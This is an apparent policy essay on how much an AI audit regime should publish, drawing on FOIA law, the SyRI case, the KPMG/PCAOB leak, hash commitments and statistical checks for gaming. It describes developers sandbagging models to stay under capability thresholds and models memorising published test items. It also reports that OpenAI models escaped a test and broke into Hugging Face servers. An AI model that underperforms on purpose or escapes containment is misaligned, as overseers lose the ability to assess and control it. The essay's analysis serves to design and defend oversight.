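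The grounds the government gave in the index do not include the risk of developers gaming the review. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds.

### The case for publishing the framework

A developer can't prepare for a rule it hasn't seen. Protect Democracy adds that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it doesn't know, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Even the companies at the briefing may not know whether their models are covered. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounts to telling companies they will know when they are making one.

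Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer their models because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than two dozen organisations argue that this could entrench the largest companies and let them shape the rules in their own favour.

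The complaint also applies to open-source developers, even though the framework excludes their models. Nolan found that companies working with open models don't know whether they could submit one, and that some fear losing customers to closed models with government approval. If approval helps sell a model, its developer may want the government to review it and would then need to know how to qualify.

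Published criteria also make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose two developers submit similar models, and the government clears one in a week but holds the other for 30 days. If the criteria are public, the second developer can ask which one its model failed, and journalists can ask why similar models were treated differently. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a security problem or a grudge caused the delay. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, for Protect Democracy, that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that refused to let it use their technology in certain ways. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that secrecy also casts doubt on honest decisions, because people may suspect that a company got approval through political connections.

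Cato argues that evaluations are mainly meant to give people an independent opinion on a company's safety claims, and that a secret one can't do this. This is only partly right, because a secret review can still find dangerous faults that the developer then repairs, and the public benefits without knowing about it. But a customer deciding whether to rely on the model learns nothing from a secret review.

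In their letter, the U.S. senators argue that customers who can't predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one instead. As evidence, they note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. Many things affect a share price, so this doesn't show that customers switched, but a hospital or bank would understandably hesitate to depend on a model that could become unavailable within hours.

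Researchers also lose out when the government doesn't disclose what its review covers. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed analyses within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on safeguards can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. A list of the subjects covered would help them avoid duplicating work, though a careless developer could also use it to see which subjects the government ignores.

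### The case for secrecy

A test of hacking ability may contain working attack code or unpatched security flaws. Publishing it could help criminals even if no developer ever trained a model on it. A June directive to the government's main AI testing unit came amid growing concern that advanced models could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

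An exact threshold could also be sensitive. If the NSA revealed the score at which it considers a model dangerous, and what the score measured, a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the agency thinks AI can now carry out, and might guess which of them American networks can't withstand.

The names of the trusted partners raise a similar problem. The government says they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. If a list of partners showed which banks and power companies had received early help finding their weaknesses, attackers could focus on the others.

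A voluntary scheme also depends on developers being willing to hand over valuable unreleased models. The order promises them confidentiality and says it will protect their intellectual property, and they might stop cooperating if lawsuits could expose what they had shared. An unpublished framework is also quicker to revise as models change, which was one of Barr's arguments against opening the Federal Reserve's stress tests to yearly consultation.

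Finally, developers could avoid a published review by sandbagging, which means making their models do badly on the hacking tasks that determine coverage.

Advocates of publication accept much of this. The coalition letter concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and Cato accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out an attack. The two sides are mostly arguing about different things:

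| Argument | Coverage rule and procedure | Content of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need notice | They can't prepare without these | They need to know the subjects, but not the tasks |
| Small developers need equal treatment | Some large companies have already seen these | Matters only if some developers have seen the tasks |
| Outsiders need to detect favouritism | They need criteria to compare decisions with | The tasks add little |
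| The public needs grounds for trust | People can see what the review sets out to do | Somebody must judge the tests, but it could be a cleared expert |
| Criminals could misuse the tests | Hardly applies | Applies fully |
| Foreign governments could learn about US defences | Applies to an exact threshold and partners' names | Applies fully |
| Developers could game the review | Depends on what it costs them to stay outside | Applies to any fixed set of tasks |

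The government could therefore publish most of a framework like this one and keep the tests secret. It is less clear whether the threshold should be public, and critics of the secrecy disagree. Cato wants the definition of a covered model to be public, while Protect Democracy has left the classified threshold out of its lawsuit.

### Public thresholds in the EU and California

The EU and California both publish thresholds based on the computing power used in training. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk and puts it under the strictest rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like the Illinois law, it puts heavier duties on developers that also have revenue above $500 million.

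A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross these lines. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it is above the EU threshold and below California's.

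To bring that model under the EU threshold without making it smaller, the developer would have to cut the training text from 15 trillion tokens to about 4.2 trillion, which would probably make the model much worse. But a developer that had planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations could get below the threshold by cutting less than 5 per cent, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Publishing the threshold therefore mainly encourages evasion by developers who are already close to it.

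There is good evidence of this behaviour in taxation. Spain monitors companies more closely if their revenue exceeds €6 million, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found an unusually large number of companies reporting revenue just below that figure. Revenue is probably easier to understate than computing power, since an AI developer often rents its computers from a company that knows how much the developer used.

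There is much less evidence about AI developers. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold did not stop companies from building large models. Some well-known models fall below it. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, but training costs and US restrictions on exporting chips to China are more likely explanations than EU law. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a change in training methods.

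Any cluster of models just below a threshold would be hard to detect. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. There are also too few frontier models for the statistical methods that work on thousands of Spanish companies.

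The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's 10^25 threshold if other evidence suggests that it poses systemic risk, so staying just under the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Most developers can tell from the threshold whether their model will be treated as a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models from the few who try to exploit it.

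A threshold based on what a model can do, like the one in the US order, reflects a model's danger better than one based on computing power, but it is easier to evade by making the model underperform. Suppose the government covers any model that completes at least 60 of 100 secret hacking tasks. Even if the number 60 were secret, a developer could avoid coverage by making its model fail nearly all the tasks. Publishing the number would still help the developer, because it could aim for a score of 55, which looks less suspicious than a score of 5.

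The government could instead describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Developers would then know roughly which models the threshold covers, but they would learn very little about how to pass or fail the secret tasks. A foreign government would learn little about American defences.

### When courts accept the gaming argument

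American law sometimes lets an agency withhold information because people could use it to break the law. In records compiled for law enforcement, Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act protects techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also protects guidelines for them if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The FBI (2026) relied on this exemption and three others in a declaration defending its withholdings in a lawsuit. The tax code separately protects the IRS's standards for choosing whom to audit.

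The agency has to justify everything it withholds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains that judges examine the decision afresh and interpret exemptions narrowly. But the risk of circumvention doesn't have to be certain. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a federal appeals court let the IRS withhold its internal guidance on settling disputes over a type of tax shelter. People who knew the lowest settlement the IRS would accept could have calculated whether cheating was worthwhile.

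An AI audit body with enforcement powers could probably use this exemption to withhold its selection score and its methods of detecting manipulation. A voluntary review would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because it isn't obvious what law a developer would be circumventing. The exemption would be even harder to apply to the rules that developers have to follow. FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, and an agency can't use an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it.

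An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In its October letter, the government claimed that it could release nothing from the 60 pages. This is surprising for the framework, since the published order already describes what the framework had to include.

FOIA is too slow to substitute for a disclosure policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Protect Democracy waited 84 days and went to court before it received a refusal. Leading developers can release several models in that time.

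#### The Dutch SyRI case

A Dutch court considered the gaming argument in 2020 and ruled against the government. The case concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It combined different public bodies' records on housing, debts, education, work and other subjects, and ran them through a risk model. If the model marked someone as worth investigating, the system produced a risk report, which officials could keep for up to two years. The people concerned were not automatically told.

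Civil-rights organisations challenged the law behind SyRI in the District Court of The Hague. The state refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The IRS hides its formula for the same reason.

The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy. The law was not transparent enough, and nobody could adequately check how the system worked.

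The state had hidden too much even from the court. It described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of existing records, while opponents feared something much more sophisticated. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had not given them information they could verify. They also could not rule out discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they considered problematic, and the model might have unintentionally linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background.

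The judgment, which the state did not appeal, did not require it to publish every indicator. The court objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to make up for it, and noted that no independent body had to review a SyRI project before it began. The state might have had a better chance if it had shown the model to an outside reviewer and told people when it had produced a report on them.

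An AI developer couldn't rely on the judgment directly, since a company has a much weaker claim to privacy than a person whose benefits and debts officials are examining. The practical lesson is that auditors still have to let someone independent examine a rule, even if they expect people to game it.

### A minimum list

An audit body should publish at least developers' duties, the rule that determines who has them, the consequences of a violation, the reasons for each adverse finding, and how to appeal. Developers can exploit all of these to some extent, so each needs checking against the gaming objection.

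Publishing the **duties** lets developers look for loopholes. If a rule forbids a model from writing software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, a developer might let its model write the encryption program and the ransom note separately. Keeping the rule secret would leave that loophole open, and developers would be punished for breaking a rule they had never seen. The auditor should word the duty more broadly, such as a ban on giving substantial help to anyone preparing a ransomware attack, and publish a few examples of what counts. Developers would be less certain about borderline cases, but they could ask the auditor about them.

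If the **coverage rule** is public, developers can keep their models just outside it. The best protection is the EU's combination of a clear numerical threshold and a power to designate other models, provided the auditor also publishes the grounds for designation. If coverage depends on a dangerous ability, the auditor can describe the ability and withhold the tasks used to test for it. It should also tell each developer in confidence whether its own model is covered. The criteria for choosing trusted partners must be public too, because they determine who gets an advantage over competitors, but the partners' names need not be.

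The **consequences** of a violation should be public, even though a developer can then calculate whether breaking the rules would be profitable. A large fine deters developers only if they know about it. Hiding the maximum would not make a small fine like the one in Illinois any larger, so the legislature should raise it. The auditor can still keep secret how little it would accept in a settlement, as the IRS did in *Mayer Brown*. A private auditor that can't impose fines should say in advance which findings it will publish and whom else it will tell.

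Giving **reasons for an adverse finding** reveals something about the test. Suppose a model wrote working ransomware code in response to 12 of the 50 prompts that disguised the request as fiction. The auditor can tell the developer this, how serious the failure is and which duty it breached, without sharing the prompts. A careless developer might then fit its model to fictional requests, but new prompts with other disguises would expose that. An honest developer told only that its model failed might not find the fault. The public needs less detail, and the auditor can delay publishing a summary until the developer has fixed a dangerous weakness.

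Sometimes an auditor has to act before it can explain. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order in June. The senators say the reason was a national security concern that the government did not disclose at the time. A real emergency could justify such speed, but not withholding the reasons indefinitely. The auditor could promise written reasons within, say, 14 days, and let the restriction lapse if it misses the deadline.

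Developers can exploit a **route of appeal** to delay a penalty or to demand to see the evidence. The auditor can keep urgent restrictions in force during an appeal and set deadlines for both sides. It can also show the disputed prompts only to independent experts and to outside lawyers who agree not to pass them on, much as the European Commission does with confidential files. Some prompts may still leak, so the auditor should retire any it discloses. If each appeal used up 10 prompts from a pool of 1,000, and five developers each appealed twice a year, the auditor would have to replace a tenth of the pool every year.

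## Checking a secret rule, catching leaks and replacing what is known

When an auditor keeps its selection rule or its random draw secret, outsiders have to trust that it followed the rule. It could pick a company it dislikes and blame chance. A fairly simple cryptographic method lets the auditor prove afterwards that it followed the rule, without revealing the rule or the draw beforehand.

### Proving that a draw was fair

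The method relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same fingerprint. An auditor makes a hash commitment by publishing the fingerprint of a secret document. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) compares this to a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the document inside or change it.

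Suppose an auditor will check one of a developer's twelve monthly reports.

1. The auditor writes down the rule, including a numbered list of the reports and how a random number will pick one. It also generates a secret key, which is a very long random number.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the rule and the key together, and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. At a time fixed in advance, an outside source publishes a random number. The auditor combines this with the key, and the result picks the report.
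4. After the audit, the auditor publishes the rule and the key. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and repeat the draw.

In a toy version, the key is 7,351, the public number is 4,208, and the rule is to add them, divide by 12 and take the remainder. The sum is 11,559 and the remainder is 3, so the auditor checks the March report. A developer that knows only the public number can't rule out any month. A real key would have dozens of digits, and the auditor would combine the numbers with a hash function instead of adding them.

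If the draw used only the public number, a developer that knew the rule would know immediately that the auditor was going to check August, because dividing 4,208 by 12 leaves 8. With only the key, the auditor could try different keys until one picked the month it wanted, and a computer can try millions in minutes. When the draw uses both, and the auditor has to commit to the key before the public number exists, the auditor can't control which month is picked.

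The key also protects the secret rule from guesswork. If the auditor published the fingerprint of the word "March" without the key, the developer could compute the fingerprints of all twelve months and see which one matched.

NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes. Some people distrust them because NIST once standardised a random number generator that very likely contained a back door for the National Security Agency. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining numbers from several sources. If five organisations each commit to a number before any of them reveals one, the combination is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose at random.

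The auditor must also fix the list of candidates in advance, or it could add invented entries and later assign them to whichever developer it wanted to audit. With only twenty models, it can publish the list.

Revealing the rule after each draw is a problem if the auditor wants to reuse it. The auditor can instead publish separate fingerprints for the rule and the key, reveal only the key to the public after the draw, and show the rule to a trusted reviewer. Each draw needs a new key, because a developer could use an old one to predict the next draw.

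### What the proof leaves out

An auditor could publish a meaningless fingerprint, or destroy the key and refuse to explain the draw. Observers would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues point out that an oversight body could assume the worst, as American courts may do when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. An auditor could commit to its rule, the facts about each model and the resulting selection, then prove that the rule and the facts lead to that selection. It could also prove that changing a developer's nationality would not have changed the result. Kroll and colleagues admit that such methods can be inefficient for some applications.

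These checks don't show that the rule was sensible. A rule to audit only developers whose names begin with A would pass all of them. They also don't show that the facts were correct, that the auditor examined each model equally thoroughly, or that nobody on its staff tipped off a friend.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools can't guarantee an algorithm is unbiased, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. The IRS could have proved that it followed its selection rules perfectly and still have audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others. Somebody therefore has to examine the rule itself and its results.

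### Who checks the auditor

| Check | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers read the rule before the auditor uses it | Criteria that are pointless, unfair or easy to game | Few people are both qualified and independent of the developers |
| An inspector general has access to all the auditor's records | Whether staff follow the rule, and whether it works | The auditor may reject the recommendations |
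| A statistician tests the selection records for bias | Groups that the auditor picks more often than their faults justify | This needs many audits, including random ones |
| The auditor publishes the rule after a delay | Mistakes that insiders missed | It comes too late for developers already audited, and may give away the current rule |

Cleared reviewers are the only ones in the table who can stop a bad rule before it does harm. They can't easily tell how staff will apply it, though, so an auditor also needs someone to examine its records later.

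A bias test works poorly for a small audit body. Suppose half of twenty models come from small developers, and all four that the auditor picks are among them. A fair draw would produce this result about 4 per cent of the time, so it is suspicious but not proof of bias. The auditor should keep its selection records for years so that a reviewer can combine them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of US accounting firms, already delays publishing some of its findings. According to its report on the accounting firm KPMG (PCAOB, 2026), the law forbids the board from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to address them satisfactorily within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but the public never learns about the ones they fix.

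CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the four largest firms' inspection results have improved greatly, but concludes that any explanation must be speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. The firms may have got better, or a deregulatory government may have made the PCAOB less strict. An AI auditor could reduce such doubts by publishing its old rules and selection records a fixed time after it stops using them.

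### What auditors and developers hide from each other

Auditors and developers may each need information that could expose the other's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The auditor may need the model's internal workings, its training data or a version without safeguards, which the developer wants to protect from competitors and attackers. The auditor wants to hide its questions and methods. The developer may not need to see these, but it does want to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and storing information securely, and the easiest way to check is to watch the auditor work.

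At present the developer usually has the advantage, because it can record what auditors do on its computers and, where audits are voluntary, withdraw if it dislikes the auditors' terms. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. A badly written legal requirement could give auditors too much power and put the model's security at risk.

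A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control. Secure hardware could instead run the test without showing either side the other's secrets. An early demonstration could run only fixed sets of questions, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method to guarantee that a developer isn't logging the auditor's questions.

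Identifying which version of a model the auditor tested is easier. The developer can give each version an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about how it works. The developer could also commit to a fingerprint of the model's files, though somebody would still have to confirm that customers were getting that version.

Auditors who hide their methods get less help from developers, who often know best how to test their own models. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that auditors could get many of the same benefits from deeper access to the model and more information about it. The auditors might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but they would keep more independence.

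### How KPMG obtained its regulator's inspection lists

Technical protections are of little use if the auditor's own staff give the secrets away. The PCAOB picks a sample of each large accounting firm's audits to inspect every year, and doesn't tell the firm which ones until shortly beforehand. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, describes what KPMG did next in its order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG has admitted the facts.

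KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, its criteria for choosing them, and the areas it would focus on. His new superiors soon asked for the list. Sweet testified that one of them, David Middendorf, told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". His superiors also had him brief a consultant who was building a model to predict the next year's selections.

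In 2015 KPMG had already locked nearly all the relevant files, so it mainly used the list to prepare its answers to inspectors. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG, Cynthia Holder, and read out the names of 13 clients. This time KPMG had finished the audits but could still edit the files, because the rules allowed 45 days to assemble them. Senior staff had the papers for seven banks reviewed and revised, and told colleagues that this was routine work on a programme covering 35.

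The PCAOB then had no criticisms of how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, previously a weak point, and singled out two of the audits for their quality. After it learned about the leak, it inspected audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

In early 2017 Wada gave Holder his CV and then a list of 47 clients, which he called "the grocery list", according to the Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*. KPMG was still working on these clients' audits, so it could have changed much more. But when Sweet warned a partner that the PCAOB would inspect one of her audits, the partner became suspicious and told her supervisor. The firm reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation. Holder and Sweet then took steps to destroy or fabricate evidence, according to the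 Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader and KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*.

KPMG paid $50 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating on staff training exams. Of the six people who faced criminal charges, four pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the other two, Middendorf and Wada, of wire fraud.

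None of the convictions survived. Wire fraud has to involve property, and later court rulings narrowed what counts as property. In a July 2023 filing (the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*), prosecutors conceded that the lists were not property because they had value only for regulation. A judge threw out Holder's convictions in March 2024, after she had served her eight-month sentence (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024).

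### When an AI auditor's staff move to developers

AI developers are an obvious next employer for an auditor's staff, and probably pay more. An auditor can limit what departing staff take with them by making each draw only a few days before the audit, so that no list for the whole year exists to steal. It can also split the secret key between two people, so that neither can work out the draw alone.

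People can still remember the selection criteria and test questions. The auditor should require employees to report any discussion of a job with a developer, and should remove their access to the criteria and questions as soon as such discussions start. A waiting period before they can join a developer would give the auditor time to replace the criteria and questions they know, but a long one could make it harder to recruit good people.

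The PCAOB's ordinary inspections did not reveal the leak, and even led to praise for KPMG. An AI auditor could pick a few extra models or topics at the last minute and compare the results with those of its planned audits. It should also protect people who report leaks, since this one came to light only because a KPMG partner reported it.

KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing an audit report. An AI developer could similarly send its logs, as it creates them, to storage that it can't alter. The auditor's contracts, and preferably the law, should specifically forbid leaking or using confidential audit plans, because the KPMG prosecutions show that general fraud law may not cover such conduct.

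### Testing for signs of gaming

Gaming can leave traces even if nobody reports a leak. A developer's results might improve sharply just before each audit, or be excellent on the topics an auditor usually checks and poor on the rest. An auditor with both published and withheld questions can compare the model's scores on the two sets.

Suppose a model passes 95 per cent of 200 published items and 85 per cent of 200 comparable withheld ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

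√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.03

The gap of 0.10 is about 3.4 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, the published score would exceed the withheld one by 0.10 or more in fewer than one in a thousand audits. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is about 0.04 to 0.16.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are several innocent ones:

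- The withheld items may be harder, despite the auditor's efforts to match them.
- The withheld answer key may contain more errors, because fewer people have checked it.
- The published items may have entered the training data by accident.
- The developer may have used the published items to find real faults and fixed those, while the withheld items cover other faults.

The auditor can test the first two by giving both sets to models that developers finished before the items were published. If those models score 90 and 84, then 6 of the 10 points probably come from the questions, and chance could easily explain the other 4. It is better to avoid the problem by writing all 400 items first and choosing at random which 200 to publish. Rewording the published items can reveal memorised answers, though not whether the developer intended the model to memorise them.

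The auditor should rely on the withheld score while it investigates, even though the gap may be accidental. It should accuse the developer of cheating only if it has other evidence.

An auditor that tests many models should require a large gap before investigating. If it tested 20 honest models and investigated every one whose published score was at least two standard errors higher, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of investigating at least one. Small gaps are also hard to detect. With scores of 90 and 85 per cent, the auditor would need about 350 items in each set for the gap to reach two standard errors.

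### Choosing the model that suits the developer

A developer can also game an audit by training many models and submitting the most convenient one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Models that are almost equally accurate overall often disagree about individuals, so a lender in a dispute with one applicant could look for an accurate model that rejects that applicant.

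They call this soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, the developer edits the model's internal numbers directly to get the answer it wants. Whether an auditor can detect either depends on what it sees:

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
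| Also a plan for the model search, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

A cherry-picked model can pass even when the auditor has the code, because rerunning the code produces the same model. The code doesn't show how many others the developer trained and discarded.

Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets and kept those whose error was no more than 1 per cent above that of a model chosen in good faith. For 48.5 per cent of applicants in a German credit dataset, at least one of these models reversed the decision. The same was true of 38.4 per cent of defendants in a dataset on re-arrest, 12.8 per cent of applicants for home-equity credit, and 4.6 per cent of people in a dataset on income. Requiring the models to do well on several measures instead of one reduced the figures to 35.0, 22.9, 9.3 and 3.4 per cent respectively.

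Cherry-picking can also change an overall conclusion. In the good-faith model, climate change accounted for 32 per cent of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California. Among similarly accurate models, the estimate ranged from −11 to 48 per cent.

Chou and colleagues recommend that developers of one-off analyses register in advance which models they will try and how they will choose among them, as drug companies do for the statistical analysis of clinical trials. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that required this, though some researchers do it voluntarily. For products that change constantly, they suggest keeping dated versions, so that anyone settling a dispute can use the version from the original decision.

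These experiments used tables of data, and Chou and colleagues note that language models may behave differently. A developer could also get around registration by searching in secret first and then registering a plan that leads to the model it has already chosen. To prevent this, it should register before it gets the data or let the auditor check its computing records. A hash commitment would let the developer register its plan without showing it to competitors.

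If several selection formulas predict faults equally well, an auditor, too, could cherry-pick the one that spares a favoured developer. The auditor should therefore register how it will choose a formula before it sees which developers each one would select.

### When to replace a criterion, and what it costs

An auditor should decide in advance what will make it replace secret material, since it may be tempted to keep using a compromised test to save money. Good reasons include a confirmed leak, a gap between scores on published and withheld tests that has no innocent explanation, and someone who knows the material leaving to work for a developer. The auditor should also limit how many times it reports scores from a hidden test before replacing it, because the test becomes less reliable as developers learn from their scores. The material should have an expiry date too, in case nobody notices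 a leak. KPMG, for example, had access to confidential PCAOB information for almost two years.

After a leak, an auditor should replace only what people can exploit. If a list of audit dates leaks, the auditor can draw new ones with almost no effort. If the prompts leak, it can write new ones to the same design. A leaked selection formula may need new weights, but not if it uses only facts that developers can't easily change. Developers' duties should stay the same no matter how well developers know them, unless the wording contains a loophole.

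The auditor should avoid changing criteria during an audit and should say which version of a test produced each score. Staufer and colleagues also want reports to state what would make an evaluation obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

Replacing a test makes it harder to track progress over time. Suppose a model scores 85 on the old test and its successor scores 80 on the new one. The successor may be worse, or the new questions may be harder. To find out, the auditor can give both tests to the same models. If five models average 84 on the old test and 78 on the new one, the new test is about 6 points harder, and the successor's 80 equals about 86 on the old test.

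This conversion goes wrong if developers have fitted those five models to the old test. Their old scores would be too high, so the new test would look harder than it is, and the auditor would add the same inflation to every later score. The auditor should instead compare the two tests using models that developers finished before the leak.

Conversion errors also build up with each replacement. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, a comparison across four replacements has a standard error of 3 points from the conversions alone. The auditor could keep the same 50 secret questions in every version to compare versions directly, but if those questions leaked, they would distort the whole series. If the auditor has no reliable way to convert the scores, it should start a new series and say that the old and new scores are not comparable.
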